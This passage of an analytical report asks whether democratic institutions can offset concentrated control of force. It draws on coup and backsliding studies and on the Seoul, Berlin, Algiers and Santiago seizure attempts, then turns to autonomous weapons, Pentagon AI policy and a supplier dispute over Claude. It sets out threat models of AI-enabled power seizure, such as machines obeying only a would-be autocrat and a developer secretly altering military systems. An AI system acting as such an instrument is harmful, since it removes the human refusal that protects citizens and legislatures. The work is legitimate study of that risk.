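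Higher income also protected democracies. In the dataset with the longest coverage, doubling income per person was associated with about a one-third lower yearly risk of breakdown. Treisman estimates that a country as rich and as long democratic as the United States has a far lower risk than any democracy that has failed. Stanford University's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited* adds that, according to his analysis, an erosion in the quality of American democracy is still quite plausible.

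These survival models multiply risks, much as Goldstone's model multiplies odds, and don't test whether one factor can offset another. Elsewhere in the draft, however, Treisman does test for an interaction. An earlier study by Claassen combined surveys from 1988 to 2017 and found that falling public support for democracy preceded falls in V-Dem's liberal democracy score. Treisman repeated the regression but let the effect differ by type of regime. In electoral democracies, which hold competitive elections but have weaker checks and rights, a one-unit increase in support was associated with a 0.44-unit increase in the democracy score. In liberal democracies, the estimate was −0.01, with a standard error of 0.07.

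At face value, this is full compensation, because declining public support did no measurable harm where institutions were strong. If the two estimates are independent, they differ by about two and a half standard errors, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. But citizens may value democracy more when they see it under threat. In Poland, Hungary, Spain and the United States, support rose as the quality of democracy fell, and this reaction could hide real damage from low support. The test also measures small year-to-year changes in a score, which are very different from a seizure of power.

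More generally, a democracy's survival does not prove that it is strong. Svolik's *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* distinguishes democracies that survive because they are consolidated from those that survive only because circumstances are favourable. A rich, old democracy that never faces a severe crisis will look consolidated in either case.

### Populists who met a crisis

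Weyland's study comes closest to testing institutions under pressure, because every country in it had a leader with a motive to dismantle the checks on his office. He compares 30 governments in Europe and Latin America, nearly all of them populist, and then applies the results to Donald Trump's first term. He defines populists as leaders who base their power on a direct, personal bond with a mass following. Six of the 30 governments destroyed democracy: those of Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, Evo Morales in Bolivia, Rafael Correa in Ecuador, Alberto Fujimori in Peru, Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey.

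Weyland argues that each of the six needed both a weakness in the country's institutions and an opportunity to win overwhelming support. The opportunity could be an oil or gas windfall, or a severe crisis that the leader could take credit for solving. He defines an economic crisis as inflation above 50% a month or a fall in output of more than 5% in a year, and a security crisis as more than 5,000 armed insurgents.

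The following table is a recount of the cases in his published coding. Each cell shows how many leaders destroyed democracy, out of all leaders in that situation.

| Institutions when the leader took office | No crisis or windfall | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly unstable, with presidents often forced out early | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Middling, where leaders could break some rules to impose new ones | 0 of 7 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 1 |
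| Parliamentary, where a majority could legally rewrite the rules | 0 of 8 | 2 of 2 | No cases |
| None of these weaknesses (United States) | 0 of 1 | No cases | No cases |

No leader succeeded in dismantling democracy without a crisis or a windfall, even where institutions were weak. One such opportunity was usually enough in the most unstable countries and in parliamentary systems, but never where institutions were of middling strength. Argentina's Carlos Menem defeated hyperinflation and Colombia's Álvaro Uribe successfully fought large guerrilla armies, yet both failed in their bids for further re-election. Peru's Alberto Fujimori dealt with both hyperinflation and an insurgency, and had the approval of 80 to 85% of the public when he closed Congress and the courts.

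Better institutions seem to compensate only up to a limit, since somewhat better ones made up for one crisis but not for two. If the pattern holds at higher levels, even better institutions would withstand more, and an average would overstate the vulnerability of countries that have them.

The study has no cases at the top of that range, though, so it can't show whether strong institutions would withstand a large opportunity to seize power. The only country in it without an institutional weakness is the United States, which by Weyland's coding had no crisis or windfall either. The limit of two crises is also based on Peru alone. Weyland says he arrived at his combinations inductively, so he knew the outcomes when he worked out which opportunities mattered for which institutions.

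López and Luna (2021), in *Assessing the Risk of Democratic Reversal in the United States*, dispute Weyland's conclusion that American democracy is immune. They want the analysis to include structural and cultural conditions such as inequality and traditional values. In his reply, *Why US Democracy Trumps Populism*, Weyland points out that their reanalysis of his data found the same three routes to breakdown, and that the United States looks vulnerable only when they combine several changes to his method. He also disputes their coding of American inequality and values, and counts Trump's failure to stay in office after the 2020 election as support for his theory.

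Weyland also argues that polarization helped protect American democracy. Chávez and Fujimori had the backing of 70 to 80% of the public, while Trump never reached 50% because Democrats rejected him as intensely as Republicans supported him. Factionalism was the worst warning sign in Goldstone's model, so the same condition may endanger a partial democracy but protect a full one. A vulnerability score that gave polarization a single fixed weight could not capture this difference.

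Weyland extended the argument in a 2024 book, whose theory chapter is *How Institutional Constraints and Conjunctural Opportunities Condition Populism's Threat to Democracy*. Carrión, in *Populism and Democracy*, says the book covers forty cases and thinks it should settle whether a populist victory inevitably ends in a change of regime, though he expects arguments over the definition of populism to continue. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026), a Journal of Democracy essay, is much less reassuring about established democracies. It argues that older, historically grounded theories would have highlighted the risk of backsliding in the West, particularly in the United States. Backsliding is less severe than the destruction of democracy, so Weyland could be right about destruction and still have underestimated how far a strong democracy can decline.

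### Armies with political influence

Poverty and inflation are poor proxies for concentrated control of AI, because neither gives anyone command of force. The army's political power is a closer match. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a project by four master's students, covers 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. Military influence in government was its strongest predictor, more than six times as important as the next. A coup in the previous five years was associated with an increase of about 10 percentage points in predicted risk.

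Treisman found something similar when he re-examined a study of Latin America by Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán, who had linked democratic breakdowns to the attitudes of leading political actors. Their result depended on Argentina and Uruguay. Before each of the five breakdowns there, the military was a major political actor that held radical views and preferred dictatorship, and four of the five were coups.

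The LSE students also found that poverty and military spending raised the risk of a coup more in hybrid regimes, which combine elections with authoritarian rule, than in full democracies or full autocracies. The smaller effect in democracies is what one would expect if strong democratic institutions offset other dangers, but the students attribute the smaller effect in autocracies to surveillance and patronage. They don't report an interaction that shows whether strong courts or elections reduce the danger from a powerful army, which would be the useful comparison for a vulnerability index.

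In one of the students' results, however, stronger judicial constraints on the executive went with a higher risk of a coup. The students suggest that rulers in countries with concentrated power use the courts as a weapon, so courts that look strong don't actually constrain them. Svolik's account offers another explanation. If coups remove governments that are too weak, a court that constrains the government could protect a country from its president but do little to protect it from its generals, or even make a coup easier. An index that gives courts a single protection score would then overstate their protection against generals and understate their protection against presidents.

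I would not rely heavily on a student project, and the surprising sign may come from how the model combines closely related variables.

The model also missed the assault on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings in January 2023. Both failed, so a researcher who counts only successful seizures would treat them as evidence that strong institutions withstand attacks. A researcher who counts attempts would conclude that institutions don't always deter people from trying. The students recommend a 2024 IMF analysis by Cebotari and colleagues as the most recent cross-country study of what makes countries vulnerable.

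### Why institutions worked

Weyland's cases, Treisman's interaction test and the LSE results on poverty suggest that a danger does more harm where institutions are weak. This is reasonable evidence, for the kinds of power seizure that have happened so far, that institutions offset other risks, perhaps by more than an average would allow. Svolik's finding on takeovers is the main reason to doubt this.

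These researchers' explanations all depend on people who can refuse or resist. Treisman argues that educated, well-connected citizens are harder to control and can resist a leader's power grabs. The populists Weyland studied needed overwhelming support to push past courts and legislatures, and most never got it. The LSE students say officers have less reason to stage a coup where voters can remove a bad government, and are more likely to stage one when they expect others to accept it.

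An army of machines wouldn't need the public to support or accept a coup. No country in any of these datasets had a force that could act without human consent, so none combined strong institutions with concentrated automated force. A regression would still produce a risk estimate for a country with both if someone entered its automated force as, for example, an extreme case of military influence. That estimate would rest on the disputed assumption that whatever restrained human officers also restrains machines. Treisman similarly says his forecasts hold only if current trends and mechanisms persist.

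More data of the same kind wouldn't fill the gap, because it would still cover only coups by human soldiers. Studying individual coup attempts may reveal more, since they show whose cooperation was needed and what happened when those people refused.

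## Cases in which institutions met force

The attempts to seize power by force in South Korea (December 2024), Germany (March 1920), French Algeria (April 1961) and Chile (September 1973) show what a parliament or court needed from other people before its decision took effect. The first three attempts failed and the last succeeded, but someone else could pick four cases with the opposite results. These cases illustrate a mechanism, but they can't show how often institutions stop force or how much institutional strength is needed to offset a given concentration of command.

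All four cases also involved human armies, so any claim about what machines would have changed is an inference. If the units had been automated and had obeyed only the person leading the attempt, some of the obstacles he faced would have disappeared and others would have remained.

### Seoul, December 2024

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 22:27 on 3 December 2024, after a long conflict with the opposition majority in the National Assembly. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it. The attempt therefore depended on stopping lawmakers from casting 151 votes to lift it.

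The special forces needed a colonel named Kim Moon-sang to approve their helicopter flights over the capital to the Assembly. Won (2025) recounts in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* that Kim refused three times, starting at 22:46, because they wouldn't say clearly what the flights were for. This delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes, and they arrived at about 23:40.

Yoon phoned the national police chief six times, and the chief ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly, according to the Constitutional Court's *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025). Some lawmakers never got in, and others climbed over the walls. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) describes thousands of people blocking military vehicles and helping lawmakers climb over. Soldiers broke windows and entered the main building after midnight, while staff piled furniture against the doors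 of the chamber.

Yoon grew impatient. At 00:32, 00:34 and 00:36 he phoned Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, asked why the troops still weren't inside, and told him to have four soldiers carry out each lawmaker, according to OhmyNews' *낱낱이 살펴본 조성현 대령의 그날 행적... 참군인 아닌 내란가담자?*, which draws on the judgment in Yoon's criminal trial. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon gave a similar order to Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces' commander. Yoon denied it, as JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025) reports. His defence minister claimed to have told commanders to bring out "yowon", or personnel, which sounds like the Korean for lawmakers, but Kwak testified that the order came from Yoon himself, according to The Korea Times (2025). Lee said nothing in court about Yoon's orders for a long time, then gave a similar account, according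 to The Asia Business Daily's *Former Capital Defense Commander Jinwoo Lee*.

At 01:02, all 190 lawmakers who had reached the chamber voted to lift martial law. To prevent a majority, soldiers would have had to remove 40 of them, which would have taken 160 soldiers at four per lawmaker. Helicopters brought 240 soldiers to the Assembly that night, though some landed after the vote. The army probably had enough soldiers available to stop the vote if they had been willing to hurt anyone in the way.

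Two courts have given similar reasons why this didn't happen. The Constitutional Court credited the resistance of citizens and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. In September 2026 a criminal court convicted five senior commanders and gave the same two reasons why Lee's troops didn't use direct force, as the journalist 최 (2026) reports in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년*. It is easier for soldiers to carry out an order passively than to refuse it. Some of the troops on their way to an election commission office, for example, questioned their orders, then drove slowly and pulled off at rest stops.

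Other officers objected openly, and the law gave them grounds to do so. Won reports that the legal director of the Defense Counterintelligence Command and all six of her colleagues opposed seizing the election commission's servers. The army's 1st Corps sent no troops after its legal director called an order illegal, although other corps sent theirs.

### Who refused, and when

It is much harder to say which individuals stopped the attempt. Kwak says he told his men to stay out of the chamber, but the court found that he took the leading part in trying to block the vote. Kim Hyun-tae, whose soldiers broke the windows, claims he twice refused orders from Kwak, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘이재명 체포’ ‘의원 끄집어내’ 전파한 계엄군 지휘부 “명령 따랐을 뿐*. Financial News (2025) reports that the police chief testified he had decided by 23:36 not to arrest lawmakers, but he had also sealed off the Assembly. All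 three men were defending themselves and had good reason to say they had been reluctant.

The most celebrated refusal is now the subject of a trial. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who served under Lee, received a medal for telling his troops not to cross the Seogang Bridge to the Assembly. According to OhmyNews's timeline, Lee ordered him to drag the lawmakers out at 00:42. A minute later Cho called back, said his unit couldn't do this, and suggested that Lee talk to the special forces. At 00:56 Lee told him to help the special forces from outside as they brought lawmakers out, and Cho passed that order on to an officer with 15 men in the Assembly grounds. At 01:20, after the vote, Cho told the troops at the bridge to stay away.

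One special counsel, a prosecutor appointed for the martial law cases, decided not to charge Cho. The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* explains that a second indicted him in August 2026 and argued that his conduct did not amount to refusal. Segye Ilbo's *서강대교 넘지마라” 조성현 대령 결국 재판행…내란 혐의* says prosecutors reportedly have a recording in which he tells a caller, presumably Lee, that he will continue the operation. 박's *'서강대교 회군' 조성현 첫 재판…法, 종합특검에 "부동의 진술조서 현출 안 돼" 지적* says Cho denies all the charges and the court hopes to finish hearing the case on 31 December.

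Even a late refusal may have mattered, because the vote alone didn't remove the soldiers. According to an officer from Lee's command, whose testimony is reported in Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*, Yoon wanted the troops to keep trying even if the motion passed and said he could declare martial law two or three more times. ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* describes a precedent from 1952, when a president disregarded the Assembly's resolution to lift martial law. In 2024 the soldiers began to leave within minutes of the vote, and Yoon gave way at about 04:30.

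The courts also depended on other people's cooperation. On 3 January 2025, investigators came to Yoon's residence with an arrest warrant, and about 200 guards and soldiers turned them away. The investigators arrested him on 15 January, when most of the guards no longer resisted. A judge had authorized the arrest both times, and the main difference was how the guards behaved.

### The verdicts so far

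The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In February 2026, the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The judges accepted that declaring martial law isn't automatically insurrection, but ruled that sending troops to paralyse the legislature was, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol sentenced to life for leading insurrection*. The appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors are again asking for the death penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

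One of former president Yoon's convictions became final in July 2026, when South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a seven-year term for bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using the presidential guards to resist arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23 in a separate case about drone flights into North Korea. The court said he intended the flights as a provocation that would justify martial law.

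Yoon's subordinates also received long sentences. The defence minister got 30 years and the police chief 12, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon's defense minister gets 30 years as others face prison* (2026). The five senior commanders got between nine and 18 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Kim Hyun-tae, a former special forces commander, got 12 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026). But the district court acquitted two defendants in February, and the Supreme Court later overturned former prime minister Han Duck-soo's conviction for helping to legitimise the decree. It ruled by nine votes to three that prosecutors hadn't proved his intent, and sent the case back, according to WFTV's *South Korea's top court overturns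 charges against ex-prime minister*.

These verdicts are good evidence that South Korea's courts are independent, but they came after the force had failed. They would affect a future seizure mainly by giving the people asked to carry it out more reason to refuse. Lawyers for one convicted brigadier general, Kim Dae-woo, argued that refusing his orders would have been insubordination. He received five years in prison, and in another of Yoon's cases an appeals court held that public officials need not follow unlawful instructions, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*. The threat of prison can deter a machine's operators but not the machine itself.

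### Seoul with automated units

Suppose Yoon had sent machines that obeyed only him and could carry a struggling person out of a building without killing them. The passivity that both courts credited would presumably have disappeared. No unit would have stopped at a rest area, and nobody would have called Lee back to suggest that someone else do the job. Citizens could still have filled the streets, but crowds can hold up military vehicles largely because drivers don't want to run them over. Yoon would also have had much less reason to give way at 04:30, or to let investigators through his gate in January.

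The airspace rule might have survived. Kim Moon-sang could ask what a flight was for without having an opinion about martial law. If the machines had needed a code from someone outside their chain of command to take off, that person could have delayed them for 40 minutes or the whole night. Without the delay, they would have landed at about 23:00, when lawmakers were still climbing the fences.

The effect of a lock would have depended on who held the code. Kim worked in the Capital Defense Command, whose head, Lee, was sending his own troops to the Assembly. The rule caused a delay because a subordinate applied it, and a lock that Lee could open would not have delayed anyone. The case supports command-chain controls only if the second person is independent of the person seizing power. Even then, it is a single example, and permission was eventually granted.

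### Berlin, March 1920

In the Kapp Putsch, soldiers' refusal to fight initially helped the people seizing power. On the night of 12 March 1920, a naval brigade of several thousand men marched on Berlin because the government had ordered it to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz supported the brigade and wanted to make Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor. The defence minister asked his generals to fight the brigade. Nearly all declined, and General Hans von Seeckt reportedly said that troops do not fire on troops. Most ministers fled before dawn, and Kapp took over the chancellery that morning.

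Hardly anyone would work for Kapp. Social Democratic leaders and the unions called a general strike, and up to 12 million workers joined it. Berlin lost its trams and newspapers and much of its electricity and water. Senior civil servants declined to take his orders. The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, wouldn't release money without an authorised signature. By one account, Kapp asked the brigade's commander, Hermann Ehrhardt, to take the cash by force, and Ehrhardt refused, saying he was an officer, not a safe-breaker. On 17 March, as some units in Berlin turned against him, Kapp gave up and soon left for Sweden.

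If the brigade had consisted of machines, Ehrhardt's scruples and the risk of mutiny would have disappeared. The strike and the civil servants' refusal would probably have remained, because armed machines can occupy a power station without being able to run it. But the machines could have frightened some strikers back to work.

Automated labour would weaken this obstacle more than automated force would. If AI systems had run the trams, the payroll and the ministries, and had obeyed Kapp, he could have governed without most of the people who refused. A country can automate its offices and its army in either order. If one supplier provides the AI for both, whoever controls that supplier might overcome refusal by civilian workers and soldiers at once.

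### Algiers, April 1961

A coup attempt in French Algeria failed mainly because troops refused to support it. Four retired generals, led by Maurice Challe, wanted to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up the territory. In the early hours of 22 April 1961, a parachute regiment of the Foreign Legion seized Algiers and arrested the army's commander-in-chief there. The generals held the city but needed the rest of the army in Algeria, most of whose soldiers were conscripts.

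On the evening of 23 April, de Gaulle, in uniform, spoke on television and radio. He forbade every soldier to carry out the generals' orders and announced that he was taking emergency powers under Article 16 of the constitution. Conscripts listened on transistor radios in their barracks, and many then refused orders or disabled vehicles. Commanders who had been waiting to see who would win stayed loyal to the government. Pilots flew transport aircraft to mainland France, where the paratroopers couldn't use them. The revolt collapsed on the night of 25 April, and Challe gave himself up.

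De Gaulle's broadcast fits Singh's view that coups depend on what soldiers expect one another to do, because each conscript knew that the others had heard it too. The order had authority because de Gaulle was the lawful president. But if the conscripts had been machines loyal to Challe, even repeated broadcasts would have changed nothing in Algiers.

Even with automated units, the generals would have faced other obstacles. They still had to cross the Mediterranean to take Paris, and they did not command the forces on the mainland. Algeria depended on France for money and supplies, which the government could cut off. Challe also held back by choice, because he wanted to avoid a battle with French units loyal to de Gaulle. Automated units would probably have let him hold Algiers for much longer, but not take control of the French state. A second armed force under separate command stood in his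 way, which is one form of dispersion.

### Santiago, 1973

Chile had one of the strongest constitutional records in Latin America. Elected presidents had succeeded one another since 1932, and the army had a doctrine of staying out of politics. On 29 June 1973, a tank regiment attacked the presidential palace in Santiago. General Carlos Prats, the army's commander, brought up loyal troops and walked over to the tanks to demand that the crews surrender, and the revolt ended within hours.

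By 11 September, less than eleven weeks later, the officers who might have divided the armed forces had lost their posts or their power. Prats resigned in August after losing the support of his fellow generals, and President Salvador Allende replaced him with Augusto Pinochet. The navy arrested sailors who had warned politicians about a plot. On the day of the coup, the plotters pushed aside the heads of the navy and the national police, who were both still loyal to Allende.

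On 11 September 1973, the Chilean navy took the port of Valparaíso before dawn. During the morning, the police guarding the presidential palace withdrew. Air force jets bombed the palace at about noon, and President Allende died inside as soldiers captured it. The junta closed Congress. Judges kept their posts and rejected nearly all the petitions on behalf of people the army had detained.

Chile had the same constitution, Congress and courts in September as in June. The biggest change was that the armed forces now acted together, which suggests that divisions within the military had protected the institutions in June. However, on 22 August the Chamber of Deputies voted 81 to 47 to accuse Allende's government of breaking the constitution, and called on the military men in his cabinet to stop the violations. The plotters could therefore claim the support of part of the legislature. Someone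 who believes that strong institutions resist force could fairly answer that Chile's were no longer strong by September.

Automation would have made little difference on 11 September itself, since no obstacle held for more than a few hours. It would presumably have made the preparation easier, because the plotters had to deal with several commanders and with sailors who talked about the plot. If one command had controlled all the forces, the plotters would have needed only the person who held it. In June, Prats could not have persuaded automated tanks to surrender, though he could still have defeated them with his own forces.

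### The obstacles that would remain

The table sorts the main obstacles by what they depended on. The last column is inference.

| The obstacle depended on | Examples | If the units obeyed only the seizer |
|---|---|---|
| Troops refusing or stalling | Slow soldiers in Seoul, conscripts in Algeria | Gone |
| A force under separate command | Prats's troops in June 1973, the army in mainland France | Remains if it can defeat the machines |
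| Permission from someone else | Airspace approval in Seoul | Remains if the machines need it and the seizer can't give it |
| Law | The Assembly's vote, de Gaulle's emergency powers, the warrant for Yoon | Still valid, but hard to enforce |
| Money and labour | The Reichsbank and the strike in Germany, supplies to Algeria | Remains while people do the work |
| Foreign powers | Kapp's lack of foreign support | Remains, but may help either side |
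| The seizer's side holding back | Challe avoiding a battle, commanders limiting weapons in Seoul | Only the leader's own restraint remains |

Foreign powers didn't decide any of the four cases on their own, and they are an unreliable protection. The United States had worked against Allende since 1970 and recognised the junta within two weeks of the coup.

Restraint is also less dependable than it looks. In Seoul, much of it came from commanders below Yoon. Lee told his troops to go unarmed, and the army's chief of staff barred the special forces from using tasers and blank rounds, according to 최. The court counted both decisions in the officers' favour at sentencing. If machines had replaced the soldiers and taken orders directly from Yoon, neither officer could have made those decisions.

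The counterfactual assumes that the machines obey whoever leads the attempt. In Berlin, Algiers and Santiago, that leader was rebelling against the government. Machines under the government's command could have fought Ehrhardt's brigade when the generals refused to, and would probably have ended the other two revolts on the first day. Concentrated control of automated force can therefore protect an elected government from its own officers, provided the officers can't capture the controls. In Seoul, the head of state gave the orders, and machines under his command would have removed his main obstacle. If Svolik is right about old democracies, such control would protect them mainly against coups, a danger they have already largely escaped.

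## Automated force and AI systems in use today

In the imagined Seoul and Algiers cases, one person controlled machines that could hold a building without any soldier's agreement. A country with enough of these machines would meet the condition that the weakest-link argument depends on, and its courts could do little to offset concentrated control. No country is known to have such a force. But armies already have weapons that can choose and attack a target without human involvement, and for some of these, policy is the only thing that keeps a person involved.

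### Weapons that can choose a target

The US Defense Department calls a weapon autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. By that definition, autonomous weapons have existed since the early 1990s, when the Israeli Harpy drone could already find and destroy enemy radars by itself, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, an exploding drone that Ukrainian intelligence describes as autonomous. It can reportedly select and attack targets without a radio link.

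Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The share caused by automated force is much smaller, because the estimate includes remotely piloted drones. Even in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's sophisticated attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators had to pick the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could then steer themselves and detonate after losing the signal.

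The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company, are harder to classify. They can recognize targets, track them and hunt in coordinated swarms, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack. According to Just Security, some weapons that could work alone are semi-autonomous only because their owners choose to run them that way. A new order could therefore let such weapons attack without an operator's approval, with no new hardware, and an index that counted only officially autonomous weapons would miss that risk. The official count for the United States may well be zero, because on a natural reading of Pentagon policy, the military doesn't currently authorize any fully autonomous offensive weapon, although the Pentagon has never said so directly.

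Keeping a person "in the loop" also protects a country less than it seems to. Anduril advertises teams of drones commanded by a single operator. If an army has 1,000 armed drones and each needs its own pilot, someone planning to use them to seize power has to win over 1,000 people. If one operator can direct 20 drones, the planner needs only 50 operators, and every attack still has a human in the loop. Military lawyers mostly ask whether a person makes the decision to attack, but the risk of a power seizure depends on how many people make that decision and who chose them.

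The nearest thing to domestic use comes from Libya's civil war. A 2021 United Nations report described the Libyan government using the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating rival forces. Some analysts concluded that the drones selected their own targets, which the manufacturer disputes. Even if the analysts are right, the government fought with a human army and used the drones to support it.

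All of these weapons are built to destroy things. They can't carry a lawmaker out of a chamber or guard a ministry overnight, though they could kill or frighten people who might resist, or keep loyal units in their barracks. Someone trying to seize power without soldiers would also need machines on the ground. In October 2026, the US Army's acting secretary issued guidance to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, artillery and breaching systems by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That date may slip, as military timetables often do. The guidance also calls for teams of crewed and uncrewed systems, so the Army is planning for a mixed force.

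### A single command for drones

Control of these weapons is spread across the American armed forces. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and provide autonomous systems for the whole military. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January and wants the command to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. The two officials setting up the command report directly to Hegseth.

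The planned command may or may not be the kind of concentration that worries Forethought, because a headquarters can buy drones and train their crews without being the one that orders them to fire. Its approved mission covers both building unmanned capabilities and delivering "persistent combat power", which doesn't settle whether it would also give those orders. For now, the office preparing the command is small, and National Law Review expects most of the money for buying weapons to stay with the individual services. The greater danger may be in the purchasing, if one office steers every service towards software with the same hidden flaws or loyalties.

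Congress has some say over the plan, though how much is disputed. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires authorization by statute. National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, although the commander would need Senate confirmation and the special budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The officials' own memo says the defense secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress doesn't legislate. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed its own version of the command, with more limited powers to buy weapons. That bill would be a natural place to require several people's approval for large movements of automated force, since most of the weapons are still to come.

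### What Directive 3000.09 binds

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon last reissued in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained this before the reissue. Unless a weapon is exempt, it must go through a demanding review by senior officials before the Pentagon can develop it.

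Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that officials can waive the review and that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively. The directive's purpose is a bigger limitation for an index of power seizure. The Pentagon wrote it to make failures less likely and less harmful, and a weapon that carries out an unlawful order as instructed hasn't failed in that sense. The senior reviewers also serve under the defense secretary, so they offer little protection against him or the president.

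The directive is also easy to change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year. The deadline passed in September, but news reports had mentioned no new version by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

Trump's memorandum defines the chain of command as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", which would presumably exclude an order to arrest the opposition. But it gives nobody outside that chain the job of deciding what is lawful, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, observe that accountability rests with the military chain of command instead of outside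 regulators. The colonel who delayed the helicopters in Seoul had a specific power to withhold permission, which a definition alone would not have given him.

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out a comparable policy in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A single loyal, well-trained operator could satisfy the British standard or the American one. Both were written with the laws of war in mind, and an assessor can learn very little from them about whether a prime minister or president could turn the weapons on the legislature.

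### When a supplier says no

Forethought counted suppliers' terms of service among the safeguards a leader would find hard to remove. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given some reason to doubt that.

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, says the company then dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon argued that a private vendor shouldn't dictate how the military uses technology it has bought. Negotiations broke down, and on 27 February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared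 the company a supply chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* puts the threatened contract at up to $200 million. Anthropic could have lost much more, since the designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it.

The government used two statutes, and the courts have so far split over them. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as "illegal and baseless". She found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the Pentagon had based its risk assessment on a misunderstanding of how the technology works. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply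 Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law depends on what a company does and not on its motives. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorized.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department.

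A supplier was able to refuse, and its refusal made the disagreement public, but it is much less clear that the refusal prevented anything. A buyer can go to another supplier, and Trump's memorandum orders agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors quickly. The extra suppliers that Forethought recommends also make each one's refusal easier to ignore. If each of five companies independently had a 50% chance of refusing an improper use, all five would refuse only about 3% of the time. A high score for dispersion across suppliers would then be weak evidence of whether a president could find a willing one.

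The memorandum further weakens the supplier's position by directing agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* calls this the most striking provision, because a company could not withdraw its model even if it had safety concerns about the military's use of it. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year.

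There is a good argument for that provision. A company that can switch off an army's AI has a great deal of power over the state, and Forethought's secret-loyalty scenario depends on a developer changing military systems without anyone noticing. The provision makes that scenario harder to carry out, but it also removes one of the few parties outside the government who could have interrupted an unlawful order. Requiring consent from both the military and an independent body before a system is used domestically might guard better against a power seizure, but neither side in the dispute is independent enough to fill that role. Anthropic has commercial interests, and its executives are unelected.

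### Rules that tell a model to refuse

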